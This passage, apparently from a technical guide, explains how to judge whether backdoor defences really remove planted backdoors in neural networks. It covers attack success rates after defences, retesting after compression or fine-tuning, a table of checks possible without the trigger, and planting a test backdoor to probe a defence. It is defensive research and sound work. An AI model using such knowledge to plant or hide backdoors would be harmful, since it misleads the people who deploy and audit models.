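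Good results on one kind of backdoor did not carry over to the other. Two defences designed for quantisation left the ASR of an ordinary BadNets backdoor at 96.1% and 83.4%. Yang and colleagues also list Fine-Pruning, I-BAU and RNP as effective only against ordinary backdoors, though their paper promotes a rival method.

Retesting makes sense for ordinary backdoors too. If a defence has offset the old connection instead of removing it, compression or fine-tuning might weaken the offset more than the connection. The evaluator should repeat the checks on the version to be deployed, and again whenever someone fine-tunes it, compresses it or deletes data from it. The twin should go through the same changes, because they can also make an ordinary model easier to fool.

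### What a defender can check without the trigger

Most of these checks require the trigger, so only a researcher who planted the backdoor, or a defender who has recovered the trigger, can run them in full:

| Check | What it requires | Possible without the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| ASR of the original trigger | The trigger, the target label and the model's answers | No |
| Search for an adjusted trigger | The trigger, the target label, and the model's weights or output scores | No |
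| Retuning with the original trigger | The trigger, the target label and write access to the weights | No |
| Retuning with a new trigger | Write access and a clean model for comparison | Partly, by trying each class as the target |
| Retesting after fine-tuning, compression or deletion | A copy of the model to change | Partly: she can make the change and repeat the other checks, but can't measure the ASR |
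| Accuracy in each class | Labelled clean images and the model's answers | Yes |
| Effect of the defence on a clean model | A clean model with the same architecture and training | Yes, if she has one |
| Trial run with a planted backdoor | A clean model and the means to train it | Yes |

A defender can't build an exact twin, because she doesn't know which training examples were poisoned. Xu and colleagues suggest using an independently trained clean model instead, such as an earlier version the company still has. For clean accuracy, this substitute was off by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, Fine-Pruning and SAU. For Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, the error was between 1.58 and 6.79 points, so the defender would need several clean models. They should also have the same architecture, because the same fine-tuning procedure lowered a clean Mistral-7B model's score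 on a general knowledge test by 26.0 points and a clean Qwen2.5-7B model's by only 7.7. Xu and colleagues did not measure how well such substitutes work for reactivation tests.

For the trial run, the defender plants her own backdoor in a clean model, applies the defence with the settings she intends to use, and then tries to revive the backdoor. Since she knows the trigger, she can run every check in the table. If the backdoor returns easily, she has good reason not to trust the defence on the suspect model. If it doesn't, the defence works on the backdoor she planted, but the attacker may have planted a different kind.
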